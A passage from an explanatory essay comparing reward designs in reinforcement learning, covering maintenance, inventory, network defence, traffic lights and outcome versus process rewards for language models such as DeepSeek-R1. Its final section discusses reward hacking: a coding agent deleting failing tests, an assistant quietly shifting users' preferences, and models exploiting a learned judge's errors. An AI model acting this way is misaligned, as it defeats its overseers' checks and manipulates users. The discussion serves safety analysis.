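As with the crashed cart, the costs leave out lost production. If the owner lost slightly more than 1 per step for each failed bearing, the planner's schedule would be cheaper than letting all six fail, even with a failure cost of only 100. Here the designer should correct the costs before adding any expert rules.

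The larger penalty barely changed the results. When the original failure cost was 5,000, DQN trained with a penalty of 50,000 still let everything fail. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat suggest that discounting gave distant failures too little weight to influence the agent. But discounting should only make an agent postpone a service that is always available. Just before a failure, a service costs 25 plus about 100 in discounted running costs, far less than the 50,000 penalty. The researchers also mention other possible causes, including poor exploration and the scale of the rewards.

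The mask usually reduced failures more, but at a much higher cost. It forced the agent to service a bearing but didn't require it to choose the one that was wearing out. With a failure cost of 100, masked DQN had five failures and a total cost of 33,703. That total exactly matches the cost of servicing the longest-lasting bearing all 853 times the mask forbade waiting, while the other five wore out and failed.

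The 25% threshold itself added little cost. Servicing each bearing as it crossed that threshold would take about 65 services and cost roughly 49,600, less than 1% more than the planner's schedule. A mask that allowed services only on worn bearings would have matched the engineer's intention much more closely.

At a failure cost of 5,000, PPO with the mask avoided every failure, but its total cost was equivalent to about 450 services, compared with 49 for the planner. Each method had only three training runs, so the differences between the PPO versions are uncertain. All the agents also knew exactly how much life each bearing had left, which a real maintenance crew would have to estimate.

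### What if the expert's rule is wrong?

A mistaken rule in the policy can do as much damage as one in the reward. Suppose the shop's buyer persuades the designer to forbid stock levels above 12. The reward is still minus the real cost, but the lowest cost the agent can achieve is now 400 a month instead of 120. If the network only starts with 12 as its target, the agent can learn to raise it to 16.

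In *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*, Liao, Peng and Rong (2026) studied a rule that lies between these two cases. Their network also sets a target, but for the stock on the shelf when an order arrives. Unlike DeepStock's network, it doesn't take the current stock as an input. A fixed calculation estimates how much of the current stock will remain when the order arrives, and the order makes up the difference. The network therefore can't undo the rule, even if the best policy doesn't follow it.

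They compared this network with an unrestricted one, training both on the real costs of each order. They also trained both to predict demand and delivery times, and the restricted network to predict remaining stock. With 200 days of data for each of 1,000 products, the restricted network reduced costs by 0.5% to 8% in four kinds of simulated market.

To explain why an imperfect rule can help, Liao and colleagues split the extra cost of a learned policy into two parts:

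$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \underbrace{\text{cost of the best allowed policy} - \text{lowest possible cost}}_{\text{remains however much data there is}} \;+\; 2 \times \underbrace{\text{largest error in estimating costs}}_{\text{shrinks with more data}}$$

A restrictive rule can increase the first part, but it reduces the second by leaving fewer policies to choose between. Suppose the rule costs 4% even when followed perfectly, and the errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, as they often do. The extra costs might then look like this:

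| Observations | With the rule: 4 + 40/√n | Without it: 120/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 12% |
| 400 | 6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 1.2% |

A rule that helps a new shop can hold back an established one. In tests on data from a drinks company, the restricted network usually did better than the unrestricted one. But when goods lasted only four days, both did worse than a simpler method that forecast demand and then used an ordering formula suited to short lifetimes. Since both networks did worse, the restriction can't be the whole explanation.

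As data accumulate, the designer can check whether a rule has become a limitation by retraining an agent without it. Since the rule was never part of the reward, the agents with and without it can train on the same costs, and the owner can compare their bills directly.

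## Which reward works better when both are tested on the same task?

Researchers can't compare agents trained on different rewards by their returns. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. Some agents were penalized only for losing every machine. In one set of tests, their average return was 0.0, the highest possible, even though the attacker held 9.3 machines on average. Agents penalized for each lost machine had an average return of about −493, but the attacker held an average of only 4.1 machines.

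Scoring agents with one of the two training rewards would favour the agents that trained on it. A fair comparison needs a measure of what the owner wants, applied to every agent in the same way.

### Five rewards for defending a network

Bates and colleagues ran most of their tests in Yawning Titan, a simulator in which the machines form a row. The attacker always enters at the same machine and attacks on 90% of steps, and every machine is fully vulnerable. At each step the defender can scan the network, restore one machine or place a decoy. An episode lasts 100 steps.

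The score is the number of compromised machines, averaged over the steps, so lower is better. Each step uses the higher of two counts, one taken during the step and one at its end. The usual count at the end misses a break-in if the defender restores the machine within the same step. When the attacker moves first, even a perfect defender scores 0.9, because every attack succeeds briefly. When the defender moves first and can use decoys, the best possible score is 0.

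The researchers used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines and three move orders: attacker first, defender first, and an alternating order in which the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. For each combination of network size and move order, they trained 25 agents on each reward with PPO, then tested every agent for 1,000 episodes.

| Reward at each step | Researchers' label | Average score |
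|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | Sparse | 2.00 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | Sparse | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | Dense | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | Dense | 6.29 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | Sparse | 10.29 |

The first two rewards are too close to rank with confidence, but both did much better than the rest. The exact figure for the third is doubtful, because a more detailed table lists 8.73 compromised machines for it in a network of five. With DQN instead of PPO, the five scores were 1.12, 1.48, 5.44, 3.80 and 5.98, so the same two rewards did best.

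The gaps were widest in the network of 50 machines.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, and total loss | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Clean network | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Per machine, plus actions | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Per machine | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Total loss | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

When the attacker moved first, every agent rewarded for a clean network found the best possible policy, and none of the agents trained on the other three rewards did. With the alternating order, most agents did badly whatever their reward, but the best agent under each clean-network reward scored 0.94 (lower is better). The best of the 75 agents trained on the other rewards scored 27.

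### Why did charging for each machine work worse?

The penalty per compromised machine differs from the score only in leaving out machines that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step, which can't explain a gap between 12.53 and 0.90. When the attacker moves first, a defender that restores a machine on every step ends each step with a clean network and receives no penalty. The best policy on the score is therefore also the best under the penalty, but the agents failed to learn it.

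Averaged over all network sizes, agents rewarded for a clean network restored a machine on all 100 steps. Agents trained on the cost-only reward came fairly close, restoring a machine on 88 steps and placing decoys on the other 12. The difference matters because the attacker takes an average of 0.9 machines per step. A defender that restores one machine every step gains only 0.1 per step, so it needs about ten steps to make up for one missed restore.

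The labels "sparse" and "dense" don't explain the result, since the best and worst rewards are both labelled sparse. The clean-network reward is sparse in the sense that very few of the network's possible states earn it. But a good defender earns it all the time, and when the attacker moved first, the agents collected the full 100 points per episode.

The sign of the better-performing reward doesn't matter either. In a network of 10 machines, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from this reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 whenever any machine was compromised. Every episode has 100 steps, so subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. They also replaced the penalty for each compromised machine with a reward of 1 for each clean machine. The table shows how many of 25 agents found the best policy, and the score with the alternating order.

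| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Score, alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if clean | 25 | 25 | 0.99 |
| −1 if not clean | 25 | 25 | 1.22 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 7 | 4 | 6.33 |
| +1 per clean machine | 12 | 15 | 6.80 |

A designer who wants a cost-only reward can therefore keep nearly all of the benefit by applying the same penalty whenever the network isn't clean. This reflects the owner's losses less accurately, since losing 40 machines surely costs the owner more than losing one, but it was the better reward for training.

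Bates and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can keep agents from learning the best policy. The size of the reward values may be part of the reason. When the researchers added other constants to the clean-network reward, they at first found large differences in performance, even though the best policy was the same. They traced these differences to how standard PPO updates its policy and its estimates of future reward together, with a single limit on the combined size of the two changes. The estimates start near zero, and if they have far to move, they use up most of that limit and the policy barely changes. Most of the differences disappeared once the researchers gave each its own limit.

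In a network of 50 machines, the per-machine penalties can add up to 50 in a single step, while the clean-network reward never exceeds 1. The gap in performance between the two rewards was small with 2 machines and grew with the size of the network, as expected if this difference in scale causes it, though larger networks are also harder to defend for other reasons. Dividing the total penalty by the number of machines would show how much of the gap comes from scale, without changing the best policy.

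### A signal that fades too soon

The penalty for losing every machine performed worst. Bates and colleagues attribute this to a learning signal that fades as the defender improves, because a better defender loses every machine less often and has fewer of those losses to learn from.

In a large network, an untrained agent may never receive the penalty for losing every machine, so it has no signal to learn from. Suppose there are 50 machines and no decoys, and the agent chooses at random between scanning and restoring. In 100 steps, the attacker makes about 90 captures and the agent restores about 50 machines. The attacker ends up with about 40 of the 50, so the agent is never penalized.

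Under this reward, an agent that keeps one machine clean and lets the attacker have the other 49 gets a return of 0, the same as an agent that keeps all 50 clean. Even a perfect learner would therefore have no reason to prefer the second policy.

Agents trained with the flat penalty for any compromised machine did very well, even though that penalty also becomes rare as the defender improves. It disappears only when no machine is compromised, whereas the penalty for total loss disappears even if the attacker still controls most of the network.

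### A server that matters more than the rest

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is more like an office network. Its 13 machines belong to user, enterprise and operational sections, and the attacker works through them towards an operational server, where it can disrupt the organisation's work. The researchers call each disruption an impact.

MiniCAGE comes with a hand-designed reward that, at each step, subtracts 0.1 for a compromised user machine and 1 for a compromised enterprise machine or operational server. It also subtracts 10 for an impact and 1 for restoring a machine. Bates and colleagues compared this with a reward of 1 for any step on which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the user section. They also tested a penalty of 1 for each impact, alone and combined with that positive reward.

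| Training reward | Average score | Score in the worst 5% | Restores per episode | Impacts per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66 | 0.28 |
| Clean network, and impacts | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75 | 2.56 |
| Standard charges | 1.41 | 2.02 | 86 | 0.03 |
| Impacts only | 2.77 | 3.64 | 29 | 4.93 |

The clean-network reward again had the best average, but only by 0.12 machines, and its worst cases were clearly worse than those of the standard charges.

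Restoring a machine disrupts whoever is using it, and the standard penalty of 1 for restoring reflects that disruption. Yet agents trained with the standard penalties restored more machines than agents trained on the clean-network reward, which doesn't penalize restoring. The agents with the standard penalties made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise machines, while the clean-network agents made 63 of their 66 on user machines.

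The standard penalties probably explain this. Restoring a user machine carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so leaving it compromised gives a smaller penalty in the short run. The attacker can then use it to reach the enterprise section, where the agent has to restore machines again and again. These agents apparently didn't look far enough ahead to take those later penalties into account.

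However, agents trained on the clean-network reward suffered an impact in about one in 4 episodes, compared with one in 33 for agents trained on the standard penalties. The score gives the operational server the same weight as any other machine, so an owner whose factory stops when that server fails might well prefer the agents with the worse score.

Bates and colleagues also judged the agents by the standard charges. The agents trained on those charges had the lowest mean cost, at 0.99 a step, against 1.01 for the combined reward and 1.37 for the clean-network reward alone. But they had the highest median cost, at 1.09, against 0.96 and 0.97. The researchers attribute the high means to rare impacts with large charges. That can't be the main reason for the clean-network reward's high mean, because 0.25 extra impacts per episode at 10 points each add only 0.025 a step.

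The agents penalized only for impacts had the most impacts, nearly five per episode. They were still penalized often, so the problem was more likely delay, since an impact comes some time after the mistakes that let the attacker through. Adding the impact penalty to the clean-network reward also increased impacts, from 0.28 to 2.56, which is harder to explain.

### Starting at the goal

Bates and colleagues caution that sparse rewards worked well partly because each episode begins with the network clean or nearly clean, so the defender only has to stay at the goal rather than find it. An untrained defender earns the reward in its first few steps and loses it soon after a mistake.

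The ranking of the two rewards could easily reverse if an episode began with ten compromised machines instead. A defender that restored one machine every step would reduce the number compromised by a net 0.1 per step, so it would need about 100 steps, a whole episode, to clean the network. Until then, the clean-network reward would be zero however well the defender played, while the total penalty under the per-machine reward would shrink gradually as the number of compromised machines fell.

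Training on the task reward alone did badly in the tests of HEPO, probably because most robot tasks begin far from success. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

### Turning a crystal towards a beam

An agent that starts away from its goal can still manage without a heuristic if the goal isn't too hard to find. Before many experiments on crystals, researchers have to turn the crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lines up with an X-ray beam. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this from images of the scattered X-rays. At each step, the agent can turn the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds if it gets within 5 degrees of the target in at most 50 steps.

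Their usual reward pays for progress. If $d_t$ is the remaining angle after step $t$, the agent receives

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

and another 100 on reaching the target. Because of the $\sqrt{t}$, the same progress is worth more if it comes early. The plain alternative is −1 for every step and 100 at the target. This is close to a cost-only reward, since each image on the real instrument took one or two minutes of exposure.

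Oppliger and colleagues compared the two rewards on simulated cubic crystals, with five training runs each. They measured the success rate and the number of steps, which don't depend on either reward. The agents with the plain reward learned more slowly but did equally well by the end of training.

Most routes that score well under one reward also score well under the other. For example, if a crystal is 30 degrees from its target and the agent turns it 10 degrees at a time, going straight there takes three steps, while first going one step forward and one step back takes five.

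| Route | Payment for progress, plus 100 | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 176 | 97 |
| Five steps | 161 | 95 |

The direct route is best in both columns, so the heuristic could do little to distort the final policy. The agent can also undo a wrong turn in about one step, which makes the task more like the corridor than the lock.

Cubic crystals are also the easiest case, because they have several equivalent axes and the agent can aim for the nearest. The researchers trained agents 50% longer on less symmetrical crystals. They didn't report how the rewards compared on those crystals, where the plain reward might fall further behind.

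### Charging traffic lights for delay

Average travel time is a poor reward for training an agent to control traffic lights, even though drivers mostly want shorter journeys. *Back to Basics* (2021) points out that it can be calculated only at the end of a simulation, so the signal would be extremely sparse and delayed. The paper instead penalizes the agent for queue length.

Queue length is a substitute that is still close to a real cost, because each car in a queue loses one second every second. Ten cars queueing for 30 seconds lose 300 seconds in total. Adding up the queue length over time gives the total time spent queueing, and the agent learns about each part of it immediately. The sum omits time that drivers lose by slowing down without stopping.

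*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) compared four rewards at one simulated junction, training a DQN agent three times on each.

| Training reward | Waiting time (s) | Trips completed | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus waiting time | 320.1 | 381 | 22.6 |
| Minus queue length | 9.3 | 654 | 49.5 |
| Fall in waiting time since the last step | 4.4 | 656 | 47.8 |
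| Average speed | 16.7 | 664 | 41.9 |

The agents penalized for waiting time caused by far the most waiting, yet they had the shortest average travel time. Presumably the average covers only cars that finished their trips. A signal that keeps one road green most of the time would let cars on that road finish quickly, while the cars stuck on the other road would not be counted. A designer who judged these agents by travel time alone would choose the worst of the four.

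The first and third rewards in the table have almost the same goal. Let $w_t$ be the waiting time at step $t$. If traffic keeps flowing indefinitely, the return for reducing it is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (w_t - w_{t+1}) = w_0 - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t w_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change $w_0$. The rest is the return from the plain waiting charge multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, which is 0.01 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Mundane and colleagues used. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, but the plain charge led to 320 seconds of waiting and the other reward to 4. So the agents trained on the plain charge failed to learn, as the network defenders did with the charge per machine, and the reward with the smaller numbers again worked better.

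Some researchers use pressure instead of queue length as the reward. Pressure is roughly the difference between the traffic waiting to enter a junction and the traffic on the roads leading out. Earlier studies found that pressure worked better. *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) repeated the comparison with agents that observe queue lengths and judged them by average travel time. Queue length was slightly better with one neural network design and clearly better with another, so the best reward may depend on what the agent can observe.

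Penalizing an agent for the exact quantity used to judge it also worked poorly in a simulation of a junction in Greater Manchester. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) judged agents by the average time vehicles spent stopped, keeping the best of ten training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Light traffic (s stopped) | Heavy traffic (s stopped) |
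|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Minus time lost by slowing or stopping | 6.8 | 15.8 |
| Minus the square of the total queue | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| Minus time stopped | 6.6 | 26.3 |
| Fall in time stopped | 7.2 | 29.2 |

Penalizing all lost time worked much better than penalizing only stopped time, so not every delay penalty has this problem. Rewarding a reduction in stopped time was the worst of the five, although it had worked best for waiting time in the other study. In light traffic, all five came within about a second of each other, so tests run only at quiet times would have given a designer little reason to choose one over another.

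## What happens when large models are rewarded only for the final result?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning can treat the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. On a maths problem, designers can reward the model for a correct final answer (an outcome reward) or for each correct step (a process reward). An outcome reward is close to a cost-only reward because it measures whether users got what they asked for. A process reward is more like a heuristic, because correct steps don't help a user who only needs the answer if that answer is wrong.

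Outcome and process rewards can score the same solution differently. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. An outcome reward would give this solution full credit because the final answer is correct, while a process reward would penalize the second step.

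### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a model to solve primary-school word problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on its final answers. Another learned by imitating complete solutions written by people, which teaches the process without a reward.

| | Final answers only | Imitating full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 23.5% | 22.3% |
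| Flawed reasoning, among right answers | 19.8% | 11.4% |

The two versions give right final answers about equally often, and the first needed at most four tokens of human-written answer per question instead of hundreds. They differ more in their reasoning, which would matter to a teacher. The first version reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on about 15% of all problems, and the second on about 9%. The exact gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

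In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then compared two ways of training a judge, a separate network that scores solutions. They trained one judge on whether final answers were correct and another on people's labels for 800,000 individual steps. Each judge scored 100 solutions per question, using questions from recent science and maths exams. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 63.8% of the questions with the judge trained on answers and 72.9% with the judge trained on steps. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same training solutions for both methods.

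These results show that training a judge on step labels makes it better. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so it could not learn which steps the judge scored highly, as a model trained with a process reward can.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek went back to rewarding final answers, on a much larger scale. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

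DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it on maths, coding and logic problems. It called the result R1-Zero. The method, known as GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each one. For maths, it compares the final answer with the known solution. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group.
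4. It makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. The sentence about two days in a day would therefore become more likely, along with the correct arithmetic around it.

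The program also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers. This reward was for layout rather than outcome, and it didn't depend on what the reasoning contained.

On AIME, an American maths competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. By the end, it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start. Part of this increase arose because its answers became much longer, and longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also found checking and backtracking in the solutions, although the reward did not score either.

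### Why not pay for the steps as well?

DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, as expert openings would have limited the backgammon program. It also tried process rewards but dropped them for three practical reasons. First, individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are expensive. Third, a model trained against a learned judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge takes more computing power.

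DeepSeek agreed that such a judge is good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had measured. But it found that the benefits during large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation. It also cautioned that its failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

Rewarding only answers also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train the final model, R1, DeepSeek first had it imitate thousands of readable solutions, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This is a heuristic reward unless users read the reasoning and care about its language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

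R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers people would prefer, while R1-Zero scored 24.7. But R1 was less accurate on a Chinese maths olympiad, at 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. DeepSeek changed many things between the two models, so neither difference isolates the effect of a single reward. Still, R1-Zero's low AlpacaEval score is what one would expect from a model that was never rewarded for writing answers that are pleasant to read.

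Later work has sought feedback on steps without using a judge trained on step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the opportunities for cheating that rule-based scoring had removed from final answers, and proposes that a program check each step against a declared type. For example, a step that should produce a list of dates would fail if it produced a single number. Persuasive wording can't get past this check, but a list of the wrong dates would.

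*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution reaches the right result and rewards it only for its final verdict. A model that checks each step correctly while it thinks is more likely to give the right verdict, so rewarding the verdict should also make it better at checking steps.

Uesato and colleagues had already found signs of this. They trained a judge only on final answers, yet its output matched people's labels for steps 85% of the time and the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. When they trained a model on this judge's scores instead of on direct checks of its answers, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this might be particular to maths, where a wrong step usually ruins the answer. If wrong steps often led to right answers, as in the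 face mask problem, a judge would learn much less about steps from the outcomes.

### Pretraining makes success possible

An outcome reward for a long piece of reasoning is extremely sparse, so R1-Zero's success may seem surprising. A network with random weights that chooses among 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token sentence about once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so it would never earn a reward from which to start learning.

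DeepSeek's starting model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of maths and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Expert knowledge therefore played a large part in R1-Zero's training, but through the initial policy rather than the reward.

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a group of 16 if all of them fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$.

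| Success rate before training | Groups with a useful signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2.4% | 32% |
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 66.1% | 99.9% |

R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME. At that accuracy, nearly every group would be useful if all questions were equally hard. DeepSeek got worse results with two smaller models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and became repetitive, and they never improved meaningfully on AIME.

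DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which is the same size as the smaller model that failed but specialized in maths. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version trained to follow instructions, so size wasn't the only obstacle. Qwen2-Math-7B's better start in maths is a likely reason it could learn, though the models differ in other ways.

Even where outcome rewards work, imitation can work better. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same starting model reached 72.6% by imitating solutions from R1, without any reinforcement learning. As with the recorded cart-pole episode, the learner was given good examples and did not have to find them itself.

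### Mazes and coloured dots

The importance of the starting success rate is easiest to see in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, the model has to draw a path to the exit, and in FlowFree it has to join pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross and together fill the grid. They first trained the model to imitate correct videos, then trained it with GRPO in groups of 16.

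With a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, the success rates changed as follows.

| Training steps | Maze | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 68.9% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| 800 | 71.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 2.5% |

Performance improved at every measurement on Maze but didn't improve at all on FlowFree. Zhu and colleagues explain that successes on FlowFree are so rare that most groups contain none.

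Rarity alone doesn't fully explain this. At a success rate of 2.4%, about a third of groups would contain a success if all puzzles were equally hard, and a lone success in a group of 16 gets a large advantage, $A = 3.87$. But if the model always solved the easiest 2.4% of puzzles and never solved the others, every group would be all successes or all failures, and the model would learn nothing. The actual distribution is probably somewhere between these extremes, so designers should check how successes are spread across problems as well as the average success rate.

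Zhu and colleagues also trained with partial credit. For FlowFree, 35% of the reward was for leaving the original dots in place, 30% for keeping each colour connected, 20% for filling the grid and only 15% for valid paths between the dots. A video in which nothing moved would earn at least 0.35. GRPO reduces the harm by subtracting the group's average reward, so the model gains nothing from credit that all 16 videos in the group receive.

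Partial credit raised success on FlowFree to 7.9%. On Maze, the model reached 72.2% with partial credit and 72.9% when rewarded for success alone, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 test puzzles. Partial credit helped where the model almost always failed and made no clear difference where it usually succeeded.

### Putting a document back together

A study of long documents had less consistent results. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from each document, shuffled them and had a language model work out where they belonged. The documents averaged 49,000 tokens, and the correct order was known without human labelling.

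One reward was 1 for the exact order and 0 otherwise. The other also gave partial credit for each paragraph in the right place, provided the model used every paragraph once. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a model that guesses will almost never get the first reward. But a random order puts one paragraph in the right place on average, which scores 0.125 under the second.

The researchers compared the trained models on RULER, a separate test of how well models use long texts, so that neither reward was also the measure of success. The two rewards worked about equally well for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but rewarding only the exact order was clearly worse for Qwen2.5-7B-1M.

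Training began with two missing paragraphs, where a guess is right half the time, and moved on to eight. This gave both models a chance to earn the stricter reward early, which may be why one of them was able to learn from it. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable, but this doesn't explain why only one model was affected. Because the study tested only two models, it mainly shows that a designer can't tell from the task alone which reward will work better.

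### What should a token cost?

Reasoning takes computing power, so a cost-only reward for a language model would penalise every token. DeepSeek didn't include such a penalty when it trained R1. On a set of 2024 maths competition problems, R1 used 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long reasoning stage, used 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%.

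Suppose a right answer is worth €1 and a million tokens cost €2. The extra reasoning then costs 1.6 cents per problem and gains 37 cents. Tokens would have to cost more than 20 times as much before the short answers scored better. R1 already used fewer than 100 tokens on questions like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still reasoned too long about some simple questions.

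A small charge can nonetheless have a large effect in GRPO. Take a question that the model gets wrong 16 times, using 5,000 tokens in half of its attempts and 15,000 in the other half. Without a charge, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing. At €2 per million tokens, the rewards are −0.01 and −0.03. Their standard deviation is 0.01, so the formula turns them into

$$A = +1 \text{ for a short failure}, \qquad A = -1 \text{ for a long failure}$$

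These are the same values that right and wrong answers get when half of the model's answers are right. On a question it can't yet solve, the model therefore learns to give up early as strongly as it learns to be correct on a question it gets right half the time. Making the penalty ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

If the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, the push towards short failures would be 50 times weaker than the push towards right answers. Another remedy is to penalize only the tokens in correct answers. This ignores what the owner spends on failed attempts, but it teaches the model to be brief only on questions it can already solve.

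A limit on length is a cruder way to control effort. DeepSeek cut off R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, which suggests the old limit had been stopping some attempts that would have succeeded.

Penalties for using tools can cause similar trouble. Suppose a right answer earns 1, each web search subtracts 0.05, and a model that is still bad at searching raises its chance of a right answer from 60% to 62%. Each search then lowers the average reward by 0.03, so training discourages it. With practice, searching might have raised the chance to 75%, for a net gain of 0.10, but the model may have stopped searching by then, much as the car stopped moving in its valley. A designer could let the model search without a penalty at first and introduce one later, as Lange and colleagues did with energy on the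 cart-pole. The token and search examples are calculations, and a real model might explore enough to overcome these problems.

### Hidden means and convincing steps

For AI safety, the main worry about outcome rewards is that they don't penalize harmful ways of getting the result. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 when a program passes its tests, and the agent can edit those tests. It would get the same reward for deleting a failing test as for fixing the program. Adding a penalty for each token used would make this worse, because deleting a test takes fewer tokens than fixing the program.

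The designer can penalize such edits after noticing them. Uesato and colleagues object that this deals only with tampering that people can detect. They describe an assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report. It might gradually steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, perhaps without anyone being able to tell. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences can't increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the action for having changed them.

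This protection depends on the raters understanding what they rate. A computer can improve a chip's layout using measurements of the chip's size and power consumption, but rating each layout takes an expert in chip design. The expert may also reject a good layout because it is unfamiliar.

Process rewards can also teach a model to write steps that only look right. *VeriGate* (2026), citing Agrawal and colleagues and Baker and colleagues (both 2025), warns that models trained directly on a step judge's scores can exploit the judge's systematic errors without reasoning any better. Uesato and colleagues add that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation inside the network. If it doesn't, rewarding convincing steps could improve the text without changing the computation that produces the answer.

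Measured results are mixed. When DeepSeek rewarded its model with a learned helpfulness score, the score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, got worse. The score was based only on the final response, not the reasoning, so the model was exploiting an outcome reward. DeepSeek limited the damage by using learned preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

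Models can also exploit rule-based rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that without the penalty for drifting from the original model, their video model could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the rule-based checker. The checker gave partial credit, so the model could earn reward for some parts without satisfying the others.

By contrast, Uesato and colleagues trained a model on a learned judge's scores for individual reasoning steps and saw no obvious cheating. Wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%. Flawed reasoning among right answers went from 3.5% to 3.8%, a change much smaller than the disagreement between raters. But they trained for at most five rounds, whereas DeepSeek's warning is about runs of thousands of training steps, which give a model far more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses.

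Taken together, these cases count more against long training on a learned score than against rewarding steps.
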